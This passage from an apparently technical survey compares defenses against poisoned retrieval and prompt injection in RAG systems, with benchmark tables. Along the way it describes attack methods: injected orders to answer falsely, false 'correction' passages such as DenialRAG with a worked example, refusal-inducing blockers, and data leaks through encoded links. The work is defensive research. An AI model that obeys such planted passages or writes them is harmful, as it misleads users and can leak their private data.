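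Suppose three passages give Everest as the answer and a fourth gives Fuji. Each pair of Everest passages has a support score of 0.9, and each Everest passage has a contradiction score of 0.9 with the Fuji passage. Only the Everest passages have any centrality, so F is 0 for them and 0.9 for Fuji, while S is 0.45, 0.35 and 0.27 for the Everest passages and 0 for Fuji. Keeping all four passages gives a total penalty of 0.9, and removing only Fuji gives a penalty of 0. Removing the third Everest passage as well would give a penalty of 2.07, which is 0.27 plus 0.9 for each of the two passages it agrees with.

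This is a minimum-cut problem, which computers can solve exactly and quickly even for long lists, though "exactly" means only that no other division has a lower cost. If three of the four passages said Fuji, they would have the higher centrality, and the same calculation would remove Everest. Unlike ReliabilityRAG, RADAR has no theorem about attacks.

RADAR can also carry an answer forward when someone asks the same question again later. It adds the previous answer to the graph as if it were another passage, called a memory node. If π is the earlier support for that answer and L is the average support from the new passages, the case for keeping it is

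πL / (πL + (1 − π)(1 − L))

An answer with earlier support of 0.8 and new support of 0.3 scores 0.63, so one bad batch of search results won't necessarily overturn it. If new support falls to 0.1, the score falls to 0.31. The formula can distinguish an attack from real news, such as a company appointing a new chief executive, only by how many passages report the change. A false answer accepted in one round would also gain support from the memory node in the next.

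Chen and colleagues tested the three defenses with a DeepSeek model. For the last two rows of the table, they collected 500 questions whose answers change over time and gave the older defenses every document retrieved so far. Each cell shows accuracy and then attack success, both measured with the poisoned passage ranked first.

| Test | RobustRAG | ReliabilityRAG | RADAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, k = 10, instruction | 64% / 7% | 69% / 15% | 69% / 11% |
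| RealtimeQA, k = 10, false statement | 62% / 13% | 70% / 14% | 70% / 11% |
| RealtimeQA, k = 50, instruction | 69% / 9% | 67% / 18% | 72% / 5% |
| RealtimeQA, k = 50, false statement | 67% / 20% | 64% / 19% | 71% / 7% |
| Changing answers, k = 50, instruction | 61% / 19% | 54% / 43% | 64% / 18% |
| Changing answers, k = 50, false statement | 45% / 34% | 54% / 28% | 64% / 18% |

RADAR performed about as well as ReliabilityRAG on ten passages and clearly better on 50 when the poison ranked first. RADAR's passage weights fall only from 0.98 to 0.37 over 50 ranks, while those in ReliabilityRAG's sampling version fall by a factor of about 175, so the top result has less influence in RADAR. When the poison ranked 50th, the two scored within a few points of each other. The "Everest or Fuji" type of attack barely affected RADAR either, but that attack was weak to begin with.

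### Looking for a majority among vectors

Other defenses find the majority by comparing embeddings instead of written answers. *PRA-RAG* (Findings of ACL 2026), described earlier, picks the combination of passages at the center of the smallest majority ball. It then averages the embeddings of the chosen passages, giving more weight to those closest to the question. The printed algorithm passes this average to the language model, which ordinarily takes text as input, so a working system presumably passes the chosen passages instead.

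As combinations get larger, clean ones are less likely to be the majority. With two poisoned passages among ten, 28 of the 45 pairs are clean, but only 56 of the 120 combinations of three are. Even a clean majority doesn't guarantee a clean center, because near-identical poisoned passages can make contaminated combinations closer together than clean ones. *PRA-RAG* states that it doesn't assume strict separation between clean and poisoned passages in embedding space, but later relies on it to argue that the center is clean. The method targets false text, not injected instructions.

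*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measures how each passage changes the hidden state of a second model, by default the open embedding model BGE-M3. The hidden state is the set of numbers in the model's last layer. A passage's shift is the difference between the hidden state for the question alone and the hidden state for the question with that passage. RAGSentinel ignores the numbers that barely change, shortens unusually long shifts, and subtracts the average shift of all the passages to remove what the shifts have in common. The shifts of the honest passages should then point in roughly the same direction.

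RAGSentinel finds that direction with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the shifts. A few extreme values have limited effect on it, though they can move an average a long way. RAGSentinel scores each passage by its angle to this center and its distance from its nearest neighbors, and the model reads the best-scoring half. The cutoff that Quan and colleagues adapt to each query never changes this selection, because by their formulas it always admits at least half of the passages. RAGSentinel therefore discards half of the passages even when there is no attack.

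The table shows accuracy and attack success under PoisonedRAG, with one poisoned passage among ten.

| Model and defense | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, none | 53% / 40% | 38% / 60% | 59% / 34% |
| Mistral-7B, RobustRAG | 69% / 11% | 57% / 30% | 87% / 3% |
| Mistral-7B, RAGSentinel | 63% / 4% | 63% / 9% | 77% / 5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, none | 56% / 38% | 43% / 51% | 60% / 32% |
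| Llama-3.1-8B, RobustRAG | 68% / 6% | 64% / 23% | 80% / 6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RAGSentinel | 68% / 3% | 60% / 6% | 71% / 5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, none | 54% / 39% | 35% / 61% | 52% / 34% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, RobustRAG | 58% / 18% | 54% / 34% | 72% / 13% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, RAGSentinel | 65% / 6% | 64% / 11% | 73% / 9% |

Discarding half of the passages at random would keep a single poisoned passage half the time, so the shifts clearly carry some information. The largest reduction in attack success is on HotpotQA, where RobustRAG struggles. RAGSentinel never generates an answer from a single passage, so it can keep two passages that each contain half of the answer. With two poisoned passages among ten, the attack success rate against Mistral stayed below 14%. With four or more, attacks succeeded more often than the model answered correctly.

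Quan and colleagues prove that the chosen half contains no poison if fewer than half of the passages are poisoned, the honest shifts lie close together, and every poisoned shift lies far enough from every honest one. The second condition is very demanding. Subtracting the average makes the shifts add up to zero, so with one poisoned passage among ten, the center of the honest shifts is one ninth as far from zero as the poisoned shift is. The theorem requires that center to be more than 1.25 times as far from zero as any two honest shifts are from each other. The poisoned shift's distance from zero must therefore be more than 11 times the largest distance between two honest shifts. Ordinary search results probably vary too much for this, so the measured results are better evidence for RAGSentinel than the theorem is.

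In the adaptive tests, attackers who knew the method chose passages to get past one part of it, which raised attack success on HotpotQA from 8% to 11%. But they could not run the second model, BGE-M3. Anyone can download BGE-M3, so an operator would have to keep the choice of model secret. Quan and colleagues leave defending against an attacker with direct access to the model as an open problem.

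### Guarantees that depend on the attacker's text

RobustRAG's certificates hold whatever a limited number of poisoned passages contain. The guarantees for the newer methods are conditional.

| Defense | What the proof limits | What it assumes about poisoned text |
|---|---|---|
| RobustRAG | The final answer | Nothing |
| ReliabilityRAG | Whether poison enters the chosen set | It leads to an answer that the NLI model usually recognizes as a contradiction |
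| PRA-RAG | How far a center moves in embedding space | Nothing for the movement, but separation from honest text for a clean center |
| RAGSentinel | Whether poison enters the chosen half | It produces a shift far from the honest ones |
| RADAR | Nothing about attacks | – |

These assumptions are about text that the attacker controls. Shen and colleagues defend theirs by arguing that an attacker who wants a particular answer has to depart from the honest answers. That is reasonable for the question about the highest mountain, because an answer of Fuji contradicts an answer of Everest. It is less convincing for one of their examples, in which an attacker wants a product included in a search summary. A page can recommend a fourth running shoe without contradicting honest pages that recommend three others.

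In an independent retest, Kumar and Sahaym ran their own version of the contradiction filter against PoisonedRAG on general, medical, financial and legal collections. The filter missed 79% to 100% of the poisoned passages and removed 19% to 53% of the harmless ones.

These results don't contradict the theorems, because the test was outside their conditions. Kumar and Sahaym planted five poisoned passages for each question and gave the filter ten candidates. On Natural Questions, 99% of the planted passages were among the candidates, so about half of the candidates were poisoned. The main theorem allows only a fifth to be poisoned, and even the theorem for perfect tests requires less than half. Five passages that all give Fuji as the answer form a set of five without a contradiction. Five honest passages can match that only if none of them disagree, and a tie goes to the set with the highest-ranked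 passage. Following its algorithm, the filter would then keep the poisoned passages and remove the honest ones.

Their version also used a small model to compare the documents themselves, whereas ReliabilityRAG compares short answers that a language model draws from them. Contradictions are probably harder to detect between whole passages, which could explain some of the misses. A fairer retest would use the original pipeline with one or two poisoned passages among ten useful ones.

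Still, PoisonedRAG's standard attack inserts five poisoned passages per question, and an operator can't count on facing a weaker one. At its error rates on Natural Questions, the filter would raise the poisoned share of the passages given to the model from about 50% to 63%.

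## Weighing passages against what the model already knows

A defense that only compares retrieved passages with one another fails once most of them are poisoned. The model's parametric knowledge, which it learned in training, is a separate source that planted passages can't change. Suppose a model is asked for the world's highest mountain and answers Everest without retrieved passages, but all five retrieved passages give Fuji. The passages agree with one another, so the conflict appears only when they are compared with the model's own answer. Several defenses therefore generate an answer from the model alone and treat passages that contradict it as suspect.

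### Writing down what the model remembers

Wang, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Astute RAG*, turn the model's knowledge into an extra passage. Their method, AstuteRAG, has three steps:

1. Without seeing any retrieved text, the model writes a short document that answers the question, or replies "I don't know" if it is unsure.
2. The system adds this document to the retrieved passages and labels each one as memory or external retrieval. The model groups the passages that agree, separates those that conflict and drops irrelevant ones.
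3. The model proposes an answer for each group, gives it a confidence score and chooses the best-supported one.

The comparison can correct errors in the model's memory as well as in the passages. When asked who plays David in *Alvin and the Chipmunks*, the model's answer from memory was Zachary Levi. Four retrieved passages named Jason Lee, and the model assigned 95% confidence to Lee and 25% to Levi.

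Wang and colleagues tested AstuteRAG on 1,042 questions, each with ten passages from Google results. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, retrieval changed a right answer to a wrong one, or the reverse, on 19.2% of questions. The model's memory was right in 47.4% of these conflicts and retrieval in 52.6%, so always favoring one source would be right only about half the time. AstuteRAG chose correctly in about 80% of them, which raised overall accuracy from 55.5% with ordinary RAG to 61.7%. The conflicts came from ordinary search errors, not from an attacker.

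Wang and colleagues report that 95% of the model's confidence scores were accurate, but the judge checked only whether each score matched the support in the grouped passages, not whether the answer was true. Claude wrote a memory passage for 69% of questions but answered only 54.5% of all questions correctly without retrieval, so probably at least a fifth of those passages were wrong.

TrustRAG makes a similar comparison in its second stage, after clustering has removed near-identical passages. The model writes fewer than 50 words from its own knowledge, then consolidates them with the remaining passages. It is prompted to exclude text that resembles instructions, gives an answer without context, or conflicts with the most consistent information. A final prompt contains both the consolidated text and the model's own knowledge, with a warning that the external text may be untrustworthy.

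In an example from Zhou and colleagues, the question is how many seasons *The O.C.* ran for, and two poisoned passages give the answer as five. Clustering removes both, leaving passages about a comedy sketch and pepper spray, which has an ingredient also abbreviated as OC. None of these gives the number of seasons, so the correct answer, four, can come only from what the model already knows.

The table shows how much the second stage adds when the attacker plants one PoisonedRAG passage. The last two columns give accuracy and attack success.

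| Model and question set | Accuracy without retrieval | Clustering only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Natural Questions | 70% | 43% / 50% | 82% / 9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HotpotQA | 38% | 43% / 47% | 66% / 18% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MS-MARCO | 75% | 45% / 47% | 83% / 11% |
| GPT-4o, Natural Questions | 76% | 57% / 35% | 83% / 4% |
| GPT-4o, HotpotQA | 64% | 54% / 46% | 84% / 6% |
| GPT-4o, MS-MARCO | 80% | 62% / 24% | 86% / 8% |

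The second stage also works against blocker documents, which are meant to make the model decline to answer. The model can use its own answer instead. On Natural Questions with Llama, these attacks succeeded at most 2% of the time, compared with 20% to 23% without a defense.

Llama's accuracy on Natural Questions stayed between 82% and 85% whether the attacker planted no passages or five. That is excellent resistance, but it also suggests the retrieved text contributes little to the answers. Mistral-Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter model, scored 70% on the same questions without retrieval and 69% with TrustRAG and no attack, so an operator could have matched TrustRAG's result by turning retrieval off.

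### Explaining which passages to use

*InstructRAG* (Wei, Chen and Meng, 2024) has the model write out its reasons for using or ignoring passages before it answers. To make examples, the method gives a model a training question, the retrieved documents and the correct answer, and asks it to explain which documents are useful and how they lead to that answer. It either puts some of these explanations in the prompt or trains the model on them. With Llama 3 8B on Natural Questions, ordinary RAG scored 56.8%, InstructRAG with examples in the prompt scored 62.1%, and InstructRAG with training scored 65.7%.

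InstructRAG never has the model produce an independent answer, so it is a weaker check than the other two. Its examples come from searches with irrelevant or mistaken results, not from attacks, and they teach the model to explain how documents support an answer. The passage that supports an answer most clearly can be a poisoned one. When Zhou and colleagues planted one PoisonedRAG passage per HotpotQA question, the attack succeeded on GPT-4o 63% of the time with InstructRAG and 48% without it.

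### When memory and passages disagree

Operators add retrieval because the model may be wrong or out of date. A check against the model's knowledge is therefore weakest on the questions that most need retrieval. There are four possible cases:

| | Passages honest | Passages poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| **Model right** | Both give Everest | Memory gives Everest, passages give Fuji |
| **Model wrong** | Memory gives a company's former chief executive, passages give the new one | Memory gives the former chief executive, passages give the attacker's choice |

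Three of these cases look the same to the system, with one answer from memory and a different one from the passages. It should use the answer from memory in the top right case and the answer from the passages in the bottom left. In the bottom right, both answers are wrong, and the system should decline to answer.

The better choice depends on how common each case is. Let p be the chance that the model's own answer is right and q the chance that the passages are poisoned. Assume that these are independent, that honest passages always lead to the right answer and that poisoned ones never do. Memory is then the better bet in a conflict if

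pq > (1 − p)(1 − q), which simplifies to p + q > 1

Suppose the model answers 90% of questions correctly from memory, and attackers have poisoned the retrieved passages for 2% of questions. Out of 1,000 questions, a system that always chose the model's own answer over the passages would stop the attack on the 18 poisoned questions the model answers correctly, but it would reject the correct answer on the 98 unpoisoned questions the model gets wrong.

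Most tests of these defenses attack every question, which in effect sets q to 1, so siding with the model's memory can never be the worse choice. Real attackers are more selective, and an operator rarely knows q for a particular question. It may be close to zero for questions about mountains and much higher for questions about a product whose maker has something to gain.

An attacker can also exploit the model's outdated knowledge. If a planted passage repeats an old answer that the model learned in training, such as last year's refund policy or the name of a former chief executive, the passage will agree with the model's knowledge. Comparing the two then makes the false answer look better supported.

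### How current models resolve a conflict

Without a defense, current models nearly always follow the passage, even when it is wrong. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) put one sentence with a wrong answer before each of 450 factual questions, mostly about creative works. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the wrong answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%.

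In another version, the model's own answer appeared in the conversation before the contradicting sentence. Claude then followed the sentence 85.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 84.0%. Getting the model's answer first, as AstuteRAG and TrustRAG do, therefore helps somewhat, but most of the protection has to come from the later instructions to compare sources.

The models held on to well-known facts more often than obscure ones. Llama 4 Maverick followed the contradicting sentence for 84.6% of subjects in the most obscure third and 53.8% in the best-known third. This is sensible, since a model is more likely to be right about something that appeared often in its training data.

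*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that the strongest and most consistent sign that a passage would fail to persuade the model was that it concerned a changeable fact. If so, models resist new information most on the subjects where their own is most likely to be stale, which makes the dilemma worse. Jeripity Venkata did not find this pattern when measuring changeability by the number of edits to a subject's database entry. However, the questions in that study were mostly about stable facts, such as who directed a film, where edits seldom mean that the answer has changed.

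The wording of the prompt also matters. When the prompt told the five models to use their own knowledge but still included the false sentence, the models followed that sentence between 6% and 71% of the time, depending on the model. An operator who wants an answer based only on a model's own knowledge should ask in a separate call that contains no passages.

### Facts the model cannot have learned

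Natural Questions and HotpotQA are old enough that models have probably seen many of the answers in training. A defense that answers from the model's memory instead of the retrieved passages can therefore do well on both. To avoid this problem, Jung, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested TrustRAG in *CamoDocs* on NeoQA, whose questions are about invented events. NeoQA's creators released its text in encrypted form to keep it out of training data. The table shows accuracy with Llama 3.1 8B and no attack.

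| Set-up | NeoQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 3.3% | 37.2% |
| Ordinary RAG | 29.1% | 49.1% |
| TrustRAG | 5.8% | 43.7% |
| Share of passages TrustRAG removed | 91.5% | 12.8% |

On NeoQA, TrustRAG lost nearly all the benefit of retrieval. The main cause may be clustering rather than the comparison with memory, because passages about the same invented event probably resemble each other and clustering could remove them as copies. When Jung and colleagues added their own poisoned passages, written to avoid clustering together, TrustRAG removed only 55% of the retrieved text and accuracy rose to 9.1%. But no clustering cutoff from 0.10 to 0.99 brought accuracy without an attack above 12.6%, which suggests that a looser cutoff alone would not fix the problem.

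TrustRAG's prompt to keep consistent text and drop the rest can evidently help even when the model knows little about the subject. RAMDocs, a test set from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025), pairs questions about names shared by several people or things with conflicting documents. Zhou and colleagues found that accuracy was 5.8% without retrieval and 32.6% with ordinary RAG. With Llama 3.3 70B, TrustRAG scored 39.6% and AstuteRAG scored 31.8%.

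*MemoReason* (2026) separates the two sources more cleanly by replacing familiar names in a document with fictitious ones while keeping the structure, question and reasoning the same. Running a defense on both versions would show how much of its accuracy depends on the model already knowing the names.

### Attacks on the comparison

AstuteRAG and InstructRAG put all the passages in one prompt, so an injected instruction can interfere with the comparison. Shen and colleagues included both methods in their ten-passage RealtimeQA test. Each cell gives accuracy with no attack, then with the poisoned passage ranked first, then with it ranked last.

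| Model | No defense | AstuteRAG | InstructRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64 / 48 / 13% | 66 / 3 / 5% | 66 / 7 / 15% |
| Mistral-7B | 64 / 49 / 12% | 43 / 31 / 17% | 70 / 41 / 11% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77 / 49 / 64% | 60 / 45 / 61% | 68 / 56 / 52% |

With Llama and the poisoned passage ranked first, AstuteRAG's accuracy fell from 66% to 3%, far below the 48% the model reached with no defense. A small model may be unable to compare passages in several steps while ignoring a command in one of them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that AstuteRAG depends on models that follow instructions and reason well. The model also has little knowledge of its own to use on RealtimeQA's news questions.

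DenialRAG, an attack designed by Zhurekbay and colleagues, tries to override what the model already knows with an argument instead of a command. The poisoned passage names the answer that the model probably remembers and gives a reason to think that answer is mistaken. For example, season 4 of *Chicago Fire* has 23 episodes, and the attacker wants the model to answer 24. The passage first states 24 as the definitive count. It then calls 23 a common misconception from summaries that counted a two-part finale as one episode, and ends by citing updated network records.

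The denial can lead a model that learned the answer 23 in training to reject it. The attack's average success rate on Natural Questions across four models was 79.0%. It fell to 58.5% when the denial was removed and to 65.0% when the denial was moved to the last sentence.

The table shows DenialRAG's success rates with one poisoned passage and k = 5. Each cell lists the rates for Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO, in that order.

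| Model | No defense | AstuteRAG | TrustRAG | InstructRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 89 / 94 / 86% | 77 / 86 / 75% | 53 / 73 / 41% | 86 / 92 / 84% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 88 / 89 / 80% | 52 / 45 / 46% | 50 / 64 / 39% | 81 / 79 / 77% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84 / 87 / 84% | 33 / 39 / 27% | 48 / 62 / 38% | 46 / 62 / 36% |
| GPT-5-mini | 79 / 75 / 67% | 68 / 65 / 60% | 41 / 49 / 34% | 18 / 24 / 18% |
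| GPT-5.2 | 69 / 77 / 62% | 8 / 8 / 8% | 36 / 55 / 33% | 19 / 28 / 19% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 60 / 49 / 48% | 62 / 45 / 47% | 26 / 28 / 24% | 28 / 23 / 18% |

AstuteRAG nearly eliminated the attack on GPT-5.2 but did almost nothing for DeepSeek-V4 and little for GPT-5-mini. Some of this difference may come from the scoring, which counted any response containing the attacker's answer as a successful attack. AstuteRAG asks the model to propose an answer for each group, so a response could list the false answer and still reject it. On Natural Questions, DenialRAG was the most successful of the five attacks against AstuteRAG on every model except GPT-5.2.

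The other two columns may not represent the original methods. Zhurekbay and colleagues describe InstructRAG as skeptical instructions added to the prompt, whereas the original learns from worked explanations. Plain PoisonedRAG still succeeded 47% of the time against their version of TrustRAG on Llama-3.1-8B and Natural Questions. Zhou and colleagues measured 9% with both stages of TrustRAG and 50% with clustering alone, so the second stage may have done very little in the rerun.

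### Relying on memory only when it deserves it

The best response to the dilemma is to let the model's knowledge overrule the passages only when the model is confident and the fact is stable. Both conditions help keep p, the model's accuracy from memory, high. The rule p + q > 1 requires this when q, the share of questions with poisoned results, is low. If attackers have poisoned the results for 5% of questions, the model's memory should overrule the passages only on the kinds of questions it answers correctly more than 95% of the time.

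One way to estimate the model's confidence is to ask the question several times in different words, without retrieved passages, and see whether the answers agree. But answers can agree and still be out of date. A model whose training ended before a company changed its chief executive may give the old name every time. The system therefore also has to judge whether the answer could have changed since training, which is more likely for prices, policies and officeholders than for the highest mountain or the length of a finished television season.

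This rule is well suited to poisoned passages written as corrections. CorruptRAG, ToxicRAG and DenialRAG all use passages claiming that the accepted answer has been overturned. Such a claim is plausible when the question is who runs a company, but suspicious when it is which mountain is the highest. The rule would occasionally reject a real correction, such as a new survey of a mountain's height, so the system could show the user both answers instead of dropping the passage.

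AstuteRAG and TrustRAG apply part of this rule by letting the model reply "I don't know", but neither checks whether a fact is likely to change. Both also rely mostly on prompts to make the decision. *After Retrieval, Before Generation* (2025) criticizes this reliance in methods that combine retrieved passages with the model's own knowledge.

Training may help a model choose between retrieved text and its own memory. *Rethinking All Evidence* (2025) trains a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to detect and summarize conflicts between retrieved text and several accounts the answering model gives from memory. The method consistently outperformed strong RAG baselines, especially when the evidence was noisy or conflicting. Jeripity Venkata also cites a 2025 project that used reinforcement learning to teach a model when to rely on retrieved text and when to rely on memory.

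Changing the model's internals directly looks less dependable. Researchers have identified attention heads, small components of the network, that seem to favor either memory or context. But *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes later findings that these heads can switch roles when the degree of conflict between the two changes slightly. An attacker controls the wording of a poisoned passage, so an adjustment that works on one passage could fail on the next.

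For questions about private documents and recent events, p is close to zero, so a conflict with the model's memory is not evidence against a passage. The system should ignore that memory and rely on provenance and on separate answers from independent sources.

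## How retrieval defenses compare with general prompt injection defenses

Many products that retrieve documents already have some protection against prompt injection, in which a model follows commands in text that it should only read. These general defenses can stop some poisoned passages but have no effect on others. Unlike most retrieval defenses, they also address the risk that a passage might make the model take an action.

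### Four general defenses

The simplest defense marks retrieved text as untrusted, for instance with delimiters, and tells the model not to follow any instructions inside it. Spotlighting is one version of this defense. *MINE* (2026) points out that the warning must compete with the injected instruction for the model's attention.

Developers can also train a model to ignore commands in the part of the prompt that holds data. Or they can use a separate model, called a classifier, to find and remove passages that contain instructions. Classifiers trained on labeled attacks tend to do worse on styles of attack missing from their training data.

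None of these three methods comes with a guarantee. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) cites work in which adaptive attackers got past twelve recent defenses against injections and jailbreaks, including spotlighting.

The fourth defense limits what can happen when the model obeys an injected instruction. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes several such designs. In plan-then-execute, the agent decides which tools to call before it reads any untrusted text. In the dual-LLM design, one model plans and uses tools but never sees untrusted text, while a second, quarantined model reads the text and has no tools.

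### An order, a false statement and a refusal

Suppose the results for the mountain query include one of three poisoned passages. The first contains an instruction to ignore everything else and answer Mount Fuji. The second is an encyclopedia-style statement that Mount Fuji is the highest mountain. The third is written to make the model decline the question.

Prompt injection defenses may catch a document that orders the model to answer "Fuji", because documents rarely need to give the model commands. A document that falsely states that the answer is Fuji contains no command to catch. A RAG system relies on the model to take facts from passages, so a model that ignored every instruction in them could still answer Fuji. Similarly, web developers can prevent a database from running text typed into a name field as code, but that doesn't stop anyone from typing a false name.

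The *MIRAGE* attack (2025) leaves very little for a classifier to detect. It rewrites an honest document with some facts changed, keeps the original tone and structure, and works likely questions into the prose as asides. General safety filters don't help much either. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) notes that Llama Guard, a widely used filter, was trained on general safety categories, and a false claim about a mountain probably fits none of them. *MINE* proposes keeping only the retrieved text most relevant to the question. This could remove an off-topic command, but it would likely keep a false answer because the answer is highly relevant to the question.

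Quarantining the model that reads retrieved documents doesn't solve the problem of poisoning. *SPA* (2026), an agent that plans before it reads, tells its quarantined model to complete each task using only the inputs supplied. A model that follows this rule has no other source to check a poisoned input against.

Some passages that provoke a refusal contain an instruction to say that the model doesn't know, which a classifier may catch. Others contain no instruction but make the question seem unsafe or unanswerable.

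A prompt can instead ask the model to look for falsehoods. *DisarmRAG* (2025) reports that system prompts telling models to scrutinize retrieved content reduced the average attack success rate from 82.3% to 22.3%. It attributes the drop to the models checking the content for consistency and comparing it with their own knowledge. The method should therefore be much weaker on private documents and recent events.

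Isolate-then-aggregate works against all three passages because it doesn't depend on what they contain. An order or a false statement adds at most one vote for Fuji, and RobustRAG discards a reply of "I don't know". The protection ends once the attacker controls more than k' passages. A classifier could remove four passages containing orders, but the attacker could fill those four places with false statements instead, so running a classifier doesn't justify assuming a smaller k'.

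The table summarizes what each class of defense can do, with an order to use a tool added as a fourth case.

| Defense | Order to give a false answer | False statement | Refusal | Order to use a tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking, training or an injection classifier | Often stops it | Rarely | Only if it contains an order | Often stops it |
| Fixed plan or quarantined reader | No | No | No | Stops calls outside the plan |
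| Source trust | If the source has low trust | If the source has low trust | If the source has low trust | If the source has low trust |
| Filters for wording, similarity or influence | If the passage stands out | If the passage stands out | If the passage stands out | If it removes the passage first |
| Comparison with the model's knowledge | If the model knows the answer | If the model knows the answer | If the model knows the answer | No |
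| Isolate-then-aggregate | Up to k' passages | Up to k' passages | Up to k' passages | No |

### Tests on the same attacks

No published experiment seems to compare trained injection-resistant models, classifiers and aggregation on the same set of poisoned passages. Two 2025 papers by largely the same group come closest. They share several attacks and a question set, but differ in how many passages the attacker planted.

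In the CorruptRAG paper, Zhang and colleagues tested two injection defenses on Natural Questions with one poisoned passage and k = 5. The table shows attack success rates. The undefended rates match the paper's results for GPT-4 Turbo, so the tests probably used that model.

| Poisoned passage | No defense | Warning in the prompt | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | 78% | 63% | 6% |
| False correction from a template | 94% | 94% | 94% |
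| False correction refined by a model | 93% | 92% | 92% |

The classifier nearly eliminated the order but had no measurable effect on the corrections. It flagged 10% of the corrections and 20% of the harmless passages tested alongside them, so it was more likely to remove a harmless passage than a poisoned one.

The other paper is a benchmark in which Zhang and colleagues ran retrieval defenses on GPT-4o-mini, again with Natural Questions and k = 5. These are the attack success rates:

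| Poisoned passages | No defense | InstructRAG | AstuteRAG | RobustRAG | TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order to give a false answer | 94% | 41% | 42% | 28% | 3% |
| False statement (PoisonedRAG) | 62% | 57% | 58% | 31% | 5% |
| False correction (CorruptRAG) | 88% | 62% | 69% | 26% | 4% |
| Order to refuse | 85% | 7% | 8% | 53% | 1% |
| Generated text that provokes a refusal | 87% | 0% | 1% | 11% | 1% |

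RobustRAG reduced the success rates of injected instructions and false statements to similar levels, as its design would suggest. However, the test used far more poisoned passages than RobustRAG is designed to tolerate. The retrieval scores imply that the attacker planted five passages per question and that 75% to 96% of the retrieved passages were poisoned. A vote among the passages can't be reliable when most of them are poisoned, so the final model may have used its own knowledge to reject some of the attacker's keywords.

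The instruction to refuse still succeeded 53% of the time against RobustRAG. When every passage leads to "I don't know", RobustRAG has no answers left to count. It could also count a refusal worded differently as an answer.

TrustRAG's low attack success rates depend on favorable test conditions. The attacker planted several similar passages, which clustering can remove, and models can answer many questions in the Natural Questions dataset from memory. AstuteRAG and InstructRAG defended well against passages urging the model to decline to answer, but false statements still succeeded almost as often as before. A model that knows the answer can ignore an instruction to decline more easily than it can dismiss a different answer.

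Zhang and colleagues also tested the effect of adding many more correct passages to the benchmark's collection. With no other defense, this reduced the attack success rate from 62% to 3% for PoisonedRAG, from 88% to 20% for CorruptRAG, and from 85% to 2% for injected instructions to refuse. For injected instructions to give a false answer, optimized against the retriever, the rate fell from 97% to 10%. This approach works against any kind of poison because the correct passages take most of the places in the top five results. An operator can use it for important subjects that have several good sources, but not for a policy that exists on only one page.

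### Actions taken while reading

Aggregation protects only the answer. If ten separate model calls each read one passage and can send email, a poisoned passage could make its call send a customer list to the attacker, even if the other nine calls still produce the right answer.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues compare RobustRAG to a design they call map-reduce, in which separate models read separate documents. Since a document can hijack the model that reads it, they require that the model be unable to do harm. In one example, an assistant looks for invoices to send to an accounting department, and a separate model reads each file and can return only yes or no. A malicious file can still be mistaken for an invoice, but it can't make the assistant read or send anything else.

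Data can leak without a tool call if the answer includes a web address that encodes private information. The information reaches the attacker when the user clicks the link, or as soon as the application loads the address as an image. RobustRAG's keyword list would often drop an address that appears in only one answer. ReliabilityRAG gives the final model the full text of the passages it selects, so an instruction to add such a link could still work if one of those passages contains it.

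Fixing an agent's plan in advance stops injected text from adding tool calls, but not from changing the content of the planned ones. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a user asks an agent to send the day's schedule to their boss. The agent plans to read the calendar and then email the boss. An instruction in a calendar entry can't add a step or change the recipient, but it can still rewrite the body of the email. Similarly, an agent that looks up a refund policy for a customer could send that customer the attacker's version.

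*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a system from Microsoft researchers that labels each piece of data by how trustworthy and confidential it is and checks the labels against a policy before each tool call. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every injection attack in AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for agents. With the policy checks turned off, practical attacks worked against every design tested, including FIDES.

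Labels can also limit the harm from a false statement. For example, a policy could block any payment to an account number that came from an untrusted page, without determining whether the number is right. This kind of policy doesn't help if the system only outputs an answer, because there is no tool call to block.

These restrictions need to take effect when the agent first reads untrusted text, because if it disables email even a few steps later, the model may already have sent something. Dongol gives a computer-checked proof that if the agent permanently gives up the relevant tools at that point, injected calls leak nothing beyond what the same agent would reveal with a model that never obeyed untrusted text. The proof covers injections that make a single tool call, and it requires the agent to give up every tool that an injection could use.

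The proof excludes tools whose reply depends on the request, such as a search engine run by the attacker. This matters for RAG agents that search the web, because a query containing a customer's name discloses the name to such an attacker, who can then choose a reply after seeing it. These agents also need a check on what they put in their queries.

### Cordon-MAS

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon-MAS*, apply a similar separation to false statements. The model that writes the answer never sees the retrieved passages. It receives only claims that other parts of the system have extracted and checked:

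1. An Extractor reads the passages and turns them into "claim cards". Each holds one factual claim, its source and its search rank.
2. An Auditor compares the cards without seeing the passages and rejects risky ones.
3. A Gate decides whether the remaining claims are enough to answer the question, too few, or in conflict.
4. If they are enough, a Synthesizer writes the answer from them.

The Auditor gives each claim a risk score:

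R = I × (1 − S)

S is the share of other documents' claims about the same subject that agree with this one. I measures how much the answer changes when the claim is removed. The Auditor rejects a claim if R is above 0.65.

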